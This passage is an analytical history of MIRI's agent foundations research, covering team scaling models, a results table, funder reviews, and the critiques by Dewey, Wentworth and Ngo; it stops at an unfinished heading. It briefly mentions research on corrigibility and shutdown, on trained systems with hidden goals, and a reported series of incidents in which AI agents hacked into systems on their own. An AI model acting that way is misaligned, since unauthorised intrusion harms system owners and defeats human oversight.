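In 2021 Garrabrant thought the next decade might well bring significantly more attention to Wentworth's goal than the last, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. AI safety research as a whole has grown since then. A yearly survey of technical work in the field included about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, although its compilers said that part of the increase came from searching harder.

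Little of this growth went to the 2014 agenda. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* shows that much of the recent work in the field concerns the alignment of large language models. The newer theory is also mostly about neural networks. It includes singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how a network's behavior changes during training, and work on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. One AI model estimated the relevant part of this research at 400 to 600 person-years, and another at anywhere from 100 to 1,200. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the labor that MIRI's agent foundations team supplied in a decade.

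These researchers want to explain the systems that companies build, whereas MIRI studied what an ideal reasoner would do. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after working on several of MIRI's early results, combines the two interests. Its theorists study how to estimate a quantity without a proof, a problem close to logical uncertainty, and they want to apply the estimates to the behavior of trained networks.

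Some people did take up the older problems, and corrigibility attracted the most. The published work suggests that only dozens of people have contributed to the rest of the agenda since 2021, and many of them wrote a single paper or had other jobs. The contributors include Wyeth and Hutter, the group at ETH Zürich that worked on proof-searching programs, Demski's co-authors Oesterheld and Conitzer, and Mayer and Wache, who worked on finite factored sets.

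Their results are what one would expect if those areas had too few researchers. The questions had been open for years when people from outside the original team answered them. If MIRI had employed ten more such people in 2016, it would probably have had the answers sooner.

But these newcomers started from a definition or theorem that someone at MIRI had already supplied. None of them produced an accepted account of what makes a logical counterfactual correct, or of what would justify an agent in trusting a successor whose choices it can't predict. Demski has come closest to an account of such trust, but he is not a newcomer.

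The few newcomers may have avoided those questions because a paper needs something definite to prove, in which case hundreds more might have avoided them too. Or the questions may still have had too few serious attempts. A new researcher would have had to spend years on a problem with no agreed test of success and, after June 2024, without a place on MIRI's team. Probably no more people have done this since 2021 than worked on the same questions at MIRI, so the field's growth does not show what a much larger group would do with them.

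## Were new ideas the scarce input?

In 2023 Soares gave a reason why a larger team might not have helped MIRI much. He thought alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers wouldn't let it finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Almost every newcomer he saw who could lead research set off in a new direction. He found no synergy between Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's, and he didn't think adding Wentworth, Adam Shimi or Kosoy had sped up any of the others. Partners could help a leader, as Appel seemed to help Kosoy, and Soares guessed that good support might make a leader about twice as fast. But he had tried several ways to get multiple leaders working in the same direction, and all had failed.

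He thought this was normal for a young field. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and there are so many possible approaches that any two of these people will probably pursue different ones.

This is Soares's impression, and he didn't describe his attempts to combine leaders. He allowed that somebody else might succeed. One reader replied that a good researcher should expect to fail many times at managing a team before getting it right. Another blamed incentives, saying that university researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, while LessWrong rewards people for inventing their own approach. If either reader was right, better management or different incentives might have let alignment researchers combine their efforts.

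### How much the paths differ

Soares illustrated his worry with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work on that approach. Adding leaders would not help, because the first success would still come 30 years after the first leader began.

The conclusion depends on every path having the same length. Suppose instead that a path is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 40 years, and that *n* leaders start together on independent paths. Their finishing times divide the 20-year range into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, and the first success comes at the end of the first gap. The expected wait in years is therefore

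$$\mathbb E[\text{first success}]=20+\frac{20}{n+1}.$$

This is 30 years for one leader, 24 for four and 21 for nineteen. The average path takes 30 years in every column of the table below, but the value of extra leaders varies widely from column to column.

| Leaders | Every path takes 30 years | Between 20 and 40 years | Between 0 and 60 years | Success equally likely in every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
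| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 30 | 21 | 3 | 1.6 |

The last column is based on a suggestion from one of Soares's readers. If a leader is as likely to succeed in the first year as in the thirtieth, four leaders working separately are as fast as a team of four whose work adds up perfectly. Soares granted that real paths have different lengths and that new people shorten the wait at least a little.

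His guess about partners matters here too. If support doubles a leader's speed, one well-supported leader needs 15 years on average. If paths take 20 to 40 years, that is faster than nineteen leaders working alone. If they take 0 to 60 years, four leaders working alone are faster. A funder who doesn't know how much the paths differ can't tell whether to hire assistants or look for new leaders.

If the 20-to-40-year version is right, it also follows that leaders who began in 2013 could not have finished before 2033, so the lack of a solution by 2024 would not show whether they were on a good path. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. Anyone who believed both the 20-to-40-year version and that forecast would have had good reason to stop, even if they thought the research was going well.

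Soares separately modeled what he called serial time. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. Forty people would need 25 years to finish, and 4,000 would be no faster. He thought theoretical work on minds was the clearest example of research that extra people can't speed up, because the right concepts often come from someone who spends years rethinking a subject, or from a generation that grew up with a flawed version of it. A reader objected that Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, two of his examples, had both gained a great deal from collaborators.

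Soares still called this sort of theory neglected and wanted far more effort to go into it. He believed that adding people would shorten the wait less than proportionally, which is a weaker claim than saying MIRI had enough people.

### When the results came, and from whom

MIRI's main results can be dated from the list of publications on MIRI's website and from the posts that introduced Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism.

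| Year | Result | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Löbian obstacle | Yudkowsky, Herreshoff |
| 2013 | Probabilistic truth predicate | Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Bárász |
| 2013 | Limit on computable probabilities for sentences | Sawin, Demski |
| 2014 | Cooperation by proof | Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky |
| 2015 | Shutdown problem | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Armstrong |
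| 2015 | Reflective oracles | Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano |
| 2016 | Grain of truth | Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein |
| 2016 | Löb's theorem for bounded proofs | Critch |
| 2016 | Logical induction | Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares, Taylor |
| 2017 | Functional decision theory | Yudkowsky, Soares |
| 2018 | Embedded agency | Demski, Garrabrant |
| 2020 | Cartesian frames | Garrabrant |
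| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism | Kosoy, Appel |
| 2021 | Finite factored sets | Garrabrant |

Seventeen people share the credit for the fourteen results, and Yudkowsky, Fallenstein or Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote eleven of them. Another historian might add or drop a result, but the pattern would probably hold. Garrabrant has divided MIRI's work into three eras under the same three people, and he thinks all three were seeking a general theory of agency.

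Nine of the fourteen results date from the four years when agent foundations was MIRI's main effort. The publication list shows the same decline, with ten to twelve papers a year on the agenda's topics from 2013 to 2016, six in 2017, two or three in each of the next two years, two in 2021 and none since. The entries for 2024 and 2025 are about evaluations, regulation and international agreements. MIRI moved its people to other work and stopped publishing most of what they found, so the list would have shrunk whether or not the field was running out of ideas. The list also leaves out research that appeared only in posts, such as Garrabrant's essays on geometric rationality.

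The probabilistic truth predicate, reflective oracles and logical induction all avoid a paradox in the same way. Each blurs a sharp boundary, so that a sentence or program can't use the exact threshold to create a contradiction, and then uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent assignment exists. Christiano worked on the first two and Taylor on the last two. Different researchers were still getting new results from this 2013 idea three years later.

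That history is also the best counterexample to Soares's claim. In 2015 and early 2016 Garrabrant, Demski, Fallenstein and Taylor, who each led work of their own, all worked on one question and produced MIRI's best-known result. Unlike most of the agenda, their question came with a test that an algorithm would either pass or fail. Perhaps research leaders can combine their efforts once they share a target, and the people Soares was trying to combine didn't share one. This is only one case, though, and the most successful one in the record.

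The same case shows how quickly theorems follow a good definition. Garrabrant and colleagues derived dozens of them from a single condition on markets, including some that have little to do with betting, such as results about whether programs halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell this for every program. But if an efficient method lists programs that all halt, a logical inductor comes to expect by day *n* that the *n*th program halts, however long it runs. If a program never halts and the axioms can't prove that it doesn't, the inductor never becomes certain, but it learns to expect the program to outlast any time limit that a computer could calculate. Similarly, if an efficient method lists contradictory sets of axioms, an inductor based on PA learns to expect the contradictions long before anyone could find them. The proofs took skill and months of work, but the researchers no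 longer had to decide what they were trying to prove.

### Problems without definitions

In early 2015 MIRI was releasing reports such as "Formalizing two problems of realistic world models" and "Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty". At that stage, stating a problem counted as a result. Most of what remains of the agenda is still at that stage more than a decade later.

| Open problem | Stated precisely? | What is missing |
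| --- | --- | --- |
| How long the proofs are that Löb's theorem guarantees | Yes | A proof of a usable bound |
| Whether a self-predicting version of AIXI would ever choose the actions that ruin its own predictions | Yes | A proof either way |
| What would follow if a fixed program gave a different output | No | A test that a correct answer must pass |
| When to trust a successor too capable to predict | No | An account of what the agent could know about it |
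| What probability to give one unproved statement today | No | A standard that applies before the long run |
| How an agent should preserve its shutdown behavior | No | A measure of how much effort is enough |
| What counts as manipulating a person | No | A line between persuading and manipulating |
| How an agent can keep its own parts from working against it | No | A formal statement of the problem |

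Six of the eight unsolved problems have no agreed definition, as the scarce-insight explanation predicts. But a list of unsolved problems overstates the evidence for that explanation. Once someone states a problem precisely, a capable outsider can solve it, and it drops off the list, as the match between DupocBot and CupodBot did. Even if half the agenda had begun with clear definitions, most of the problems still unsolved would by now be vague.

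A better measure is how often a vague problem became a precise one. Among the four topics of highly reliable agent design, this clearly happened only with logical uncertainty, and there only for beliefs in the long run. Reflective oracles gave a precise answer about agents with unlimited computing power, and infra-Bayesianism offers one for agents whose hypotheses are incomplete, but neither has settled what it means for an agent smaller than its world to learn well. One clear success and some partial ones is a low rate for eleven years, though it is less clear how low it is for a group that averaged four people.

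### The same assumptions

Ideas may have been scarce because the people looking for them thought alike. In a reply to MIRI's strategy post, the reader who compared alignment researchers in 2024 to physicists looking for the ether wanted more of the field's money to go to people developing their own angle. The reader worried that MIRI was so attached to its concepts that it mistook their failure for the failure of the whole enterprise, and said that Einstein, Newton and Darwin had all seemed to outsiders to be doing something odd until they suddenly presented a theory that worked. But these are famous successes, and most people who do something odd for years don't end up with a theory.

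A researcher whom MIRI used to pay has made a similar criticism. This researcher thinks MIRI made important progress but could have done much more if it had been less of an echo chamber, deferred less to its founders' ideas and given more attention to earlier research.

Shared assumptions could lower a group's chance of finding a missing idea. Suppose that each of nineteen researchers has a 5% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Now suppose that they all share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being right, and that each has a 10% chance of success if it is right and none if it is wrong. Each researcher's chance is still 5%, but the group's falls to 43%, and hiring more people cannot raise it above 50%. With only four researchers, the group's chance is 19% if they are independent and 17% if they share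 the assumption. So a small team may lose little by sharing an assumption, unless the assumption is very unlikely to be right. If it has a 10% chance of being right, and each researcher has a 50% chance of success when it is, a team of four succeeds 9% of the time rather than 19%.

Wentworth's work is the closest thing to a control. He shared MIRI's goal but expected reflection to be much easier once the rest of the theory was in place. He also thought counterfactuals would follow naturally from a theory of abstraction, which would explain how a small model can leave out most of the world and still support good predictions. He has since developed "natural latents", which help explain when two agents' concepts will match. His different assumptions led him in a different direction, but his work hasn't produced an account of logical counterfactuals that other researchers accept.

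In 2022 Shimi, who was on Soares's list of leaders, tried to produce more of them through Refine, an incubator he ran at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers usually learn the field from an established researcher, absorb that person's way of seeing the problem, and then find it hard to try anything very different. Newcomers who work alone, he argued, get almost no feedback. Refine would give five people three months of pay and housing. They would spend two weeks discussing the history of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas and having them criticized by a generalist who had no research program to recruit participants into.

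Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas, and Shimi scored it zero out of five by that standard. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones, and one was still working out an idea. Another had found a gap in the field's training and support, and the last wanted to learn more before starting. Shimi blamed his own execution, saying he had no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist because he had advertised on websites and chat groups that alignment researchers already read. He didn't plan another round, partly because he had come to doubt that producing new researchers was the right goal.

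Refine didn't recruit anyone from other fields, so it didn't test whether they would see something new. It also had only five participants and lasted only twelve weeks. If one participant in twenty would eventually find a new agenda, a group of five would include no such person 77% of the time. Garrabrant took more than two years to reach logical induction, and nobody would have spotted the result after twelve weeks.

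### Too hard for people as they are

Soares and Yudkowsky are more pessimistic. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy post, they believe humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They think people should first become smarter, for example by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and leave the problem to the people who have done so. Soares has also suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on copying or improving human brains instead. He thinks this would be far less risky and that regulators would find it much easier to recognize success.

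If this view is right, a larger or more varied team probably wouldn't have finished agent foundations either. Other MIRI staff were more hopeful. Logical induction gives at least one reason for hope, since people with ordinary human brains found it without working on it for very long. But the view is about aligning a system much smarter than its makers, and people might be able to define logical uncertainty and still be unable to do that.

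Other people in the field disagree widely about how much talent the problem needs. In one LessWrong discussion, an employee of Lightcone, the organization that runs the site, guessed that the past decade's best work on agent foundations amounted to less than a tenth of what was needed. He put the chance of success at perhaps 25% if there were a hundred years to build a field slowly, and he slightly favored enhancing human intelligence instead. Another participant wanted a dozen people of Garrabrant's caliber at each of a dozen universities, 36 times the size of MIRI's average team. A third thought that hundreds of geniuses might be needed, because they considered understanding minds harder than anything people have done.

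Nobody has come close to trying this with the people already alive. A reader of Soares's essay on stacking pointed out that around 200,000 people are at least four standard deviations above average in ability. Even if all seventeen people in the table of results are in that group, they are less than one in 10,000 of it. It seems too early to conclude that the problem is beyond human ability when so few people that able have worked on it.

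### Telling a lack of ideas from a lack of variety

Corrigibility is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question, because people with different training worked on it. Russell's group, which came from machine learning, developed the off-switch game, and Thornley, who came from philosophy, proposed agents with no preference between long and short lives. MIRI hadn't worked out either formulation, as one would expect if the field had been short of people with varied training. But nearly all the progress Russell's group and Thornley made was on tolerating shutdown, the requirement that was easiest to state, which fits better with a shortage of ideas that affects everyone.

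The breakup of MIRI's team is a weaker test of whether sharing an office and a set of concepts held the research back. If it did, the former members should begin to get different results, since they have worked separately since June 2024. Demski has returned to tiling with new co-authors, but they still had to assume much of the trust they wanted to derive. However, two years is a short time, and he spent part of it looking for funding.

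MIRI could add useful evidence with little effort by publishing its failures. Most of its research after 2018 stayed private, presumably including many abandoned definitions. If researchers with different starting points kept running into the same counterexample, the difficulty probably lies in the problem itself. If the unpublished work contains only a few variations on one approach, MIRI explored much less than its 40 researcher-years suggest, and newcomers with other backgrounds would have more left to find.

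The most direct test would be to give the same undefined question, such as what makes a logical counterfactual correct, to several small groups with different training and little contact with one another. If their definitions differed from MIRI's and at least one proved useful, the shortage was of people with varied backgrounds. If every group produced familiar definitions and the familiar objections to them, more variety would probably not have helped. Five pairs working for five years would take 50 researcher-years, somewhat more than the agent foundations team supplied in its first decade.

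## Were these the wrong problems?

More staff or better ideas would not have helped MIRI if nobody could have used the answers. Some critics doubted that even a finished theory of reasoning would apply to the AI systems that companies were going to build. Wentworth wanted such a theory too, but thought MIRI had concentrated on agents that reason about themselves when it should have studied agents in general.

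### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI sent it five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

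Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and called its own judgment of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

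Reviewing papers one at a time worked badly for this research. Two of the papers were partial steps that Garrabrant's group had combined into logical induction, and Soares thought neither was compelling alone. No outside reviewer saw logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Rob Bensinger later pointed out that the review also excluded "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", the only paper MIRI had sent that was written mainly for academic readers. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano had co-written.

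Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) reports a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017. It attributes the increase to a machine learning researcher's favorable outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The low estimate of MIRI's output therefore didn't last long. The doubt about relevance was separate, because even brilliant theorems can be useless to engineers.

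### What the reviewers expected of AI

Most of that doubt was about what kind of AI was coming. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had programmed a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) so that a program could in principle verify a new version of itself, which could verify the next, for any number of generations chosen in advance. An outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser called their paper a meaningful step forward but still expected it to be irrelevant. The adviser thought people would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of such systems "is ultimately an empirical question". Another adviser expected AI systems to use logic when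 it helped but not to work by proving theorems.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based. MIRI used logic because mathematics had no better tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that a system running on rules of thumb still approximates something, and if that thing would fail, the system will probably fail too. For instance, the contrary program from the work on reflective oracles defeats any predictor that answers with certainty, whether or not the predictor uses proofs.

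Soares thought he and the advisers really disagreed about two other things. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of powerful AI came first. He had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning.

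One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Ordinary Q-learning, a method for training a program by reward, tends to overestimate how good the program's situation is. It values a situation by the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth nothing, chance errors will still make one of them look good. Double Q-learning corrects this by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it, and it improved the performance of deep networks. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

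### Dewey's estimates

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for HRAD. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI that nobody could describe well enough to be confident it was aligned. He doubted that HRAD would supply the description. His estimates were rough, and he put question marks after two of them:

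| Claim | Dewey's credence |
| --- | --- |
| HRAD results will apply to advanced AI systems | 25% |
| A mature HRAD theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | 20% |
| Other research, especially training systems to reason as people do, is more promising than HRAD | 75% |
| A mature HRAD theory would significantly help, given the other research likely to happen | 10% |

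He considered the 10% figure the relevant one for deciding whether to fund the work.

His main reason was a lack of precedents. He took the aim of HRAD to be what he called a complete axiomatic description, meaning a set of axioms that fully describes some part of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI, which came close to being such a description, seemed to have had no application, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work. He thought the approach was probably not promising, but allowed that too few people might have tried it. He also worried that any approximation fast enough to run might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

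He counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm for HRAD as further evidence against it, although he knew this could mislead. For example, few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant step forward for philosophy, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication. He found that explanation less convincing for HRAD because AI researchers had taken up corrigibility and value learning, which also came from MIRI.

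He preferred instead to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people endorsed. A commenter worried that this approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because it had received less scrutiny, perhaps a tenth as much.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory helps. It combined ideas that the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through a tree of possible moves, so it had little to add. He thought Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl were better precedents, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help designers as probability theory already did. As an example of a small early decision that did lasting harm, he cited the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text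 with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. However, he expected an AI project that lacked basic understanding to fail less dramatically. The team might well see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

### How the forecast fared

Nobody can test Dewey's 10% and 20% estimates, because they describe a mature theory and HRAD never became one. But he based them partly on the view that HRAD was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, since such AI would resemble the machine learning of 2017. That view has held up well. In his 2026 post *What just happened?*, the researcher Richard Ngo says the expectation that AGI would not require new ideas about the nature of intelligence has been vindicated. Soares hoped that basic research would change which kind of powerful AI came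 first, but it has not.

Dewey's preferred alternative has had mixed results. Companies did adopt a form of learning from people, in which human raters compare a model's answers and the model is trained toward the ones they prefer. *What just happened?* reports that raters preferred a small OpenAI model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and that the technique contributed to ChatGPT. But it argues that this work was hard to distinguish from work to make AI more capable. Dewey had hoped for training that made a system's reasoning trustworthy, which is more ambitious than training it to give answers that people like. In 2026, when a commenter told Ngo that technical safety work had become surprisingly good, he replied that this seemed bizarre after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked into systems on their own. It remains unclear whether Soares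 was right that alignment is very hard without a principled understanding of how a system reasons.

Dewey's search for precedents would still turn up little. No published work appears to use a theorem from the four HRAD topics to design or repair a deployed deep learning system. A few projects come closer:

- The shutdown tests on language models and the small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained take up the problem that MIRI posed in 2015, but they use other solutions.
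- People who study trained systems with hidden goals use ideas from the 2019 paper on learned optimization, which Garrabrant co-wrote.
- The Alignment Research Center's work on estimates without proofs resembles logical uncertainty, but the center's methods are its own.
- "Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving" (2025) has language models write programs that respond to each other's source code. It explains FairBot, but the models don't search for proofs.

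In these cases people have adopted MIRI's questions and vocabulary more than its answers. Yudkowsky had predicted something similar before the 2016 review, when he wrote that the main benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He expected a form of utility indifference that worked with real machine learning to come "much later", and usable techniques to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." By his standard the shutdown problem is a success, but it was not one of the HRAD topics. Dewey noticed in 2017 that outsiders preferred the rest of the agenda to HRAD, and they still do.

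A theory's lack of use proves little if the theory is unfinished. Logical induction is a better test because it is the agenda's strongest result and has been essentially complete for ten years. Its algorithm was never meant to be run, but its concepts could still have helped people who work on real systems. So far they have mostly helped other theorists. This is fairly good evidence for Dewey's view, although probability theory also took a long time to reach engineers.

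### Agents in general

Wentworth set out his objection in a 2021 description of his research plan. He considered MIRI the best organization doing this kind of work, but thought it had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions, in not-quite-the-right-ways". He wanted a theory that covered bacteria, cats, people, markets and trained networks. He wrote that nobody who wanted to know how a bacterium makes decisions would start with programs that search for proofs.

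Wentworth gave the tiling problem as an example. He saw an agent that copies itself as a starting point for a theory of evolution. Once the theory covered exact copies, researchers could add small random changes and compare its predictions with how organisms evolved. MIRI instead asked how one proof system could prove things about its successor, and no living thing provides data on that question. He expected the general theory to be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning offered so many examples to learn from, and more useful, because it would apply to more kinds of system.

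Garrabrant disagreed about what MIRI had been doing. He said its researchers' willingness to study proof-based agents showed that they cared little about what an agent was made of. If they had wanted a theory of one particular kind of agent, he argued, the obvious differences between proof-based agents and real ones would have put them off.

Wentworth answered by going through MIRI's results. He thought tiling agents and the grain-of-truth theorem provided examples from which someone might work out a general theory, but that there were already enough of these. Logical induction came closer to a general theory because its condition on markets could apply even to a bacterium, though he doubted it would add much to what older theorems already showed about bacteria. He called all of this work at least great and some of it brilliant, and complained only that a general theory had not been its main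 goal.

Much of the disagreement was about how central reflection is. Another participant asked whether Wentworth would see progress if somebody instantly solved all of MIRI's problems. He said he would, because he thought the solutions would require a general theory, and he would distrust a solution to the tiling problem that came without one. He expected that people could understand the agency of bacteria without understanding human agency, but not the reverse, and Garrabrant agreed. Wentworth also expected reflection to matter a great deal for AI that improves itself. He admitted that the impossibility theorems in logic were a good reason to doubt that reflection would get easier once the rest of the theory was done. He said that if he had thought reflection was the main obstacle, he would have taken a path much like MIRI's.

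By the end, the two disagreed mainly about the order in which to work. Wentworth predicted fast progress because his own research had gone quickly once he aimed directly at agents in general.

### What natural abstractions produced

He expected that within about five years, researchers studying agents would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having an agreed set of questions and tools. One route was a method for extracting the abstractions from any trained network, which he compared to the invention of the thermometer. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

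The theory starts from the observation that most details don't matter at a distance. Suppose a message passes through a long chain of people. Each person can lose information about the original but can't add any, so the amount that survives never rises. Since it can't fall below zero either, it must eventually level off, and each later step preserves whatever is left almost perfectly. Wentworth called this the Telephone Theorem. He expected these surviving quantities to be the ones that different minds would have concepts for.

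His later work with David Lorell concerns when two minds' concepts must match. Take a coin with an unknown bias and two long runs of flips, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Once the bias is known, the first run reveals nothing more about the second, and either run is enough to estimate the bias closely. A natural latent is a variable with both properties. In the exact case, suppose that one mind's concept Λ can be calculated from *X*₁ alone, as *f*(*X*₁), and also from *X*₂ alone, as *g*(*X*₂). Suppose that another mind's concept Λ′ accounts for everything the two runs have in common, so that they are independent given Λ′. Then

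$$H(\Lambda\mid\Lambda')=I\big(f(X_1);g(X_2)\mid\Lambda'\big)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda')=0.$$

Here *H* measures how uncertain Λ remains once Λ′ is known, and *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Since *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are the same quantity, they can be independent only if that quantity no longer varies. So the second mind's concept determines the first mind's. If both concepts are natural latents, each determines the other.

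This theorem would help people communicate with a machine that represents the world differently, provided that both use natural latents. The theorem doesn't show that the world contains enough of them, or that neural networks or brains use them. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the whole program had this gap, because its theorems didn't establish the central claim that a wide variety of minds will arrive at the same abstractions. They also wanted more experiments and a clearer account of how the results would help with alignment.

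The five years are almost over. Researchers still have no general method for extracting a trained network's abstractions, and those who study agency haven't settled on a shared set of questions. Wentworth had argued that MIRI's slow progress was little evidence of how hard the subject is, because MIRI had chosen the wrong target. Progress on the target he preferred has also been slow, which suggests that the subject is hard with either target, although few people have worked on his program.

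### The field's problems and MIRI's

In December 2024 Wentworth published a postmortem on the field of alignment, in which he accused almost everyone else of choosing the wrong problems. He compared most researchers to a man who loses his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thought they worked on problems where progress was easy and avoided the difficult ones that safety depended on. He recommended recruiting people with as much technical training as a physicist with a doctorate.

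The former MIRI-funded researcher who had called MIRI an echo chamber largely agreed. This researcher thought any serious approach to alignment needs mathematical tools for understanding agents, and that MIRI had discredited this idea by giving up. Many people took MIRI's defeat to mean that all such approaches were doomed. They had little reason to, since MIRI said it ended the team because results would not come in time. The researcher also wanted experiments to test the theorists' proposals. MIRI's agent foundations program mostly lacked such experiments.

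Ngo's series of posts in 2026 made a similar argument. In 2018 he had criticized what he called realism about rationality, the assumption that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum exactly, whereas biologists use fitness as a convenient summary of many complicated processes. A commenter replied that theory is often essential even in evolutionary biology, although applying it to real cases takes much more research. Ngo went on to work at DeepMind and OpenAI and was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He took it up around 2024 and now considers it the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for deep new concepts.

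He also blamed Open Philanthropy for choosing what to fund by prestige. In 2017 it gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, so less than a tenth of its AI safety spending went to MIRI. Ngo accused Dewey of deferring to researchers who didn't yet take AGI seriously. But Dewey's biggest single piece of evidence about how AI researchers saw HRAD was probably the judgment of the technical advisers, and at least Christiano and Amodei took AGI very seriously. A better complaint is that by 2017 those two worked at OpenAI on a competing approach.

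Some readers who replied to Ngo had once worked on these problems. One, who had found the main result behind MIRI's paper on cooperation by proof, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing. This reader called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to judge whether it deserved money or prestige.

A different reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that any such theory would have to leave out most of what matters. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks just like one that really is messy. Another reader pointed out that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence, and that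 their effort was tiny compared with the work on improving deep learning. Both replies are reasons to keep looking, but neither makes it more likely that the theory exists. Ngo's examples are all successes, like the ones Soares used in 2015.

One of Ngo's readers suggested that the trouble might have been timing. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before thermodynamics was developed, and they gave scientists something to measure. Another reader objected that James Watt's improved engine had drawn on Joseph Black's research on heat, but agreed that the science depended heavily on engineering. If a theory of agents develops in the same way, MIRI may have chosen reasonable problems about a decade too early, because in 2013 its researchers had no capable artificial agents to observe.

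Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both mistakenly treated an understanding of intelligence as a tool for building AGI from scratch, which made it seem irrelevant once companies were building AGI without it. *What just happened?* proposes using that understanding to align neural networks that have already been trained. Nobody has yet done this with any of MIRI's results. Trying it with logical induction, for example, would mean testing whether the kinds of bets Garrabrant and colleagues described can exploit a network's estimates of facts it has not had time to compute, and whether knowing this helps predict how the network will fail.

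## Could AI research labor have moved the agenda?

Anyone who wanted to restart the agenda could now buy research labor cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of running an AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. MIRI's agent foundations team supplied 40 researcher-years over a decade, or about 80,000 hours, which would cost $320,000 at the AI rate. MIRI spent five times that in 2015 alone. But the comparison means little unless AI researchers can do the same work.

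The work on logical induction went through every step of theoretical research. Garrabrant chose a question, how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, and looked for a definition of doing this well. He found one in a market that no efficiently computable trader can beat. He and his colleagues then stated conjectures about such markets, proved them, and judged which results mattered. In 2026 AI systems became much better at the proofs, but there is weaker evidence that they improved at the other steps.

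### Proofs of stated conjectures

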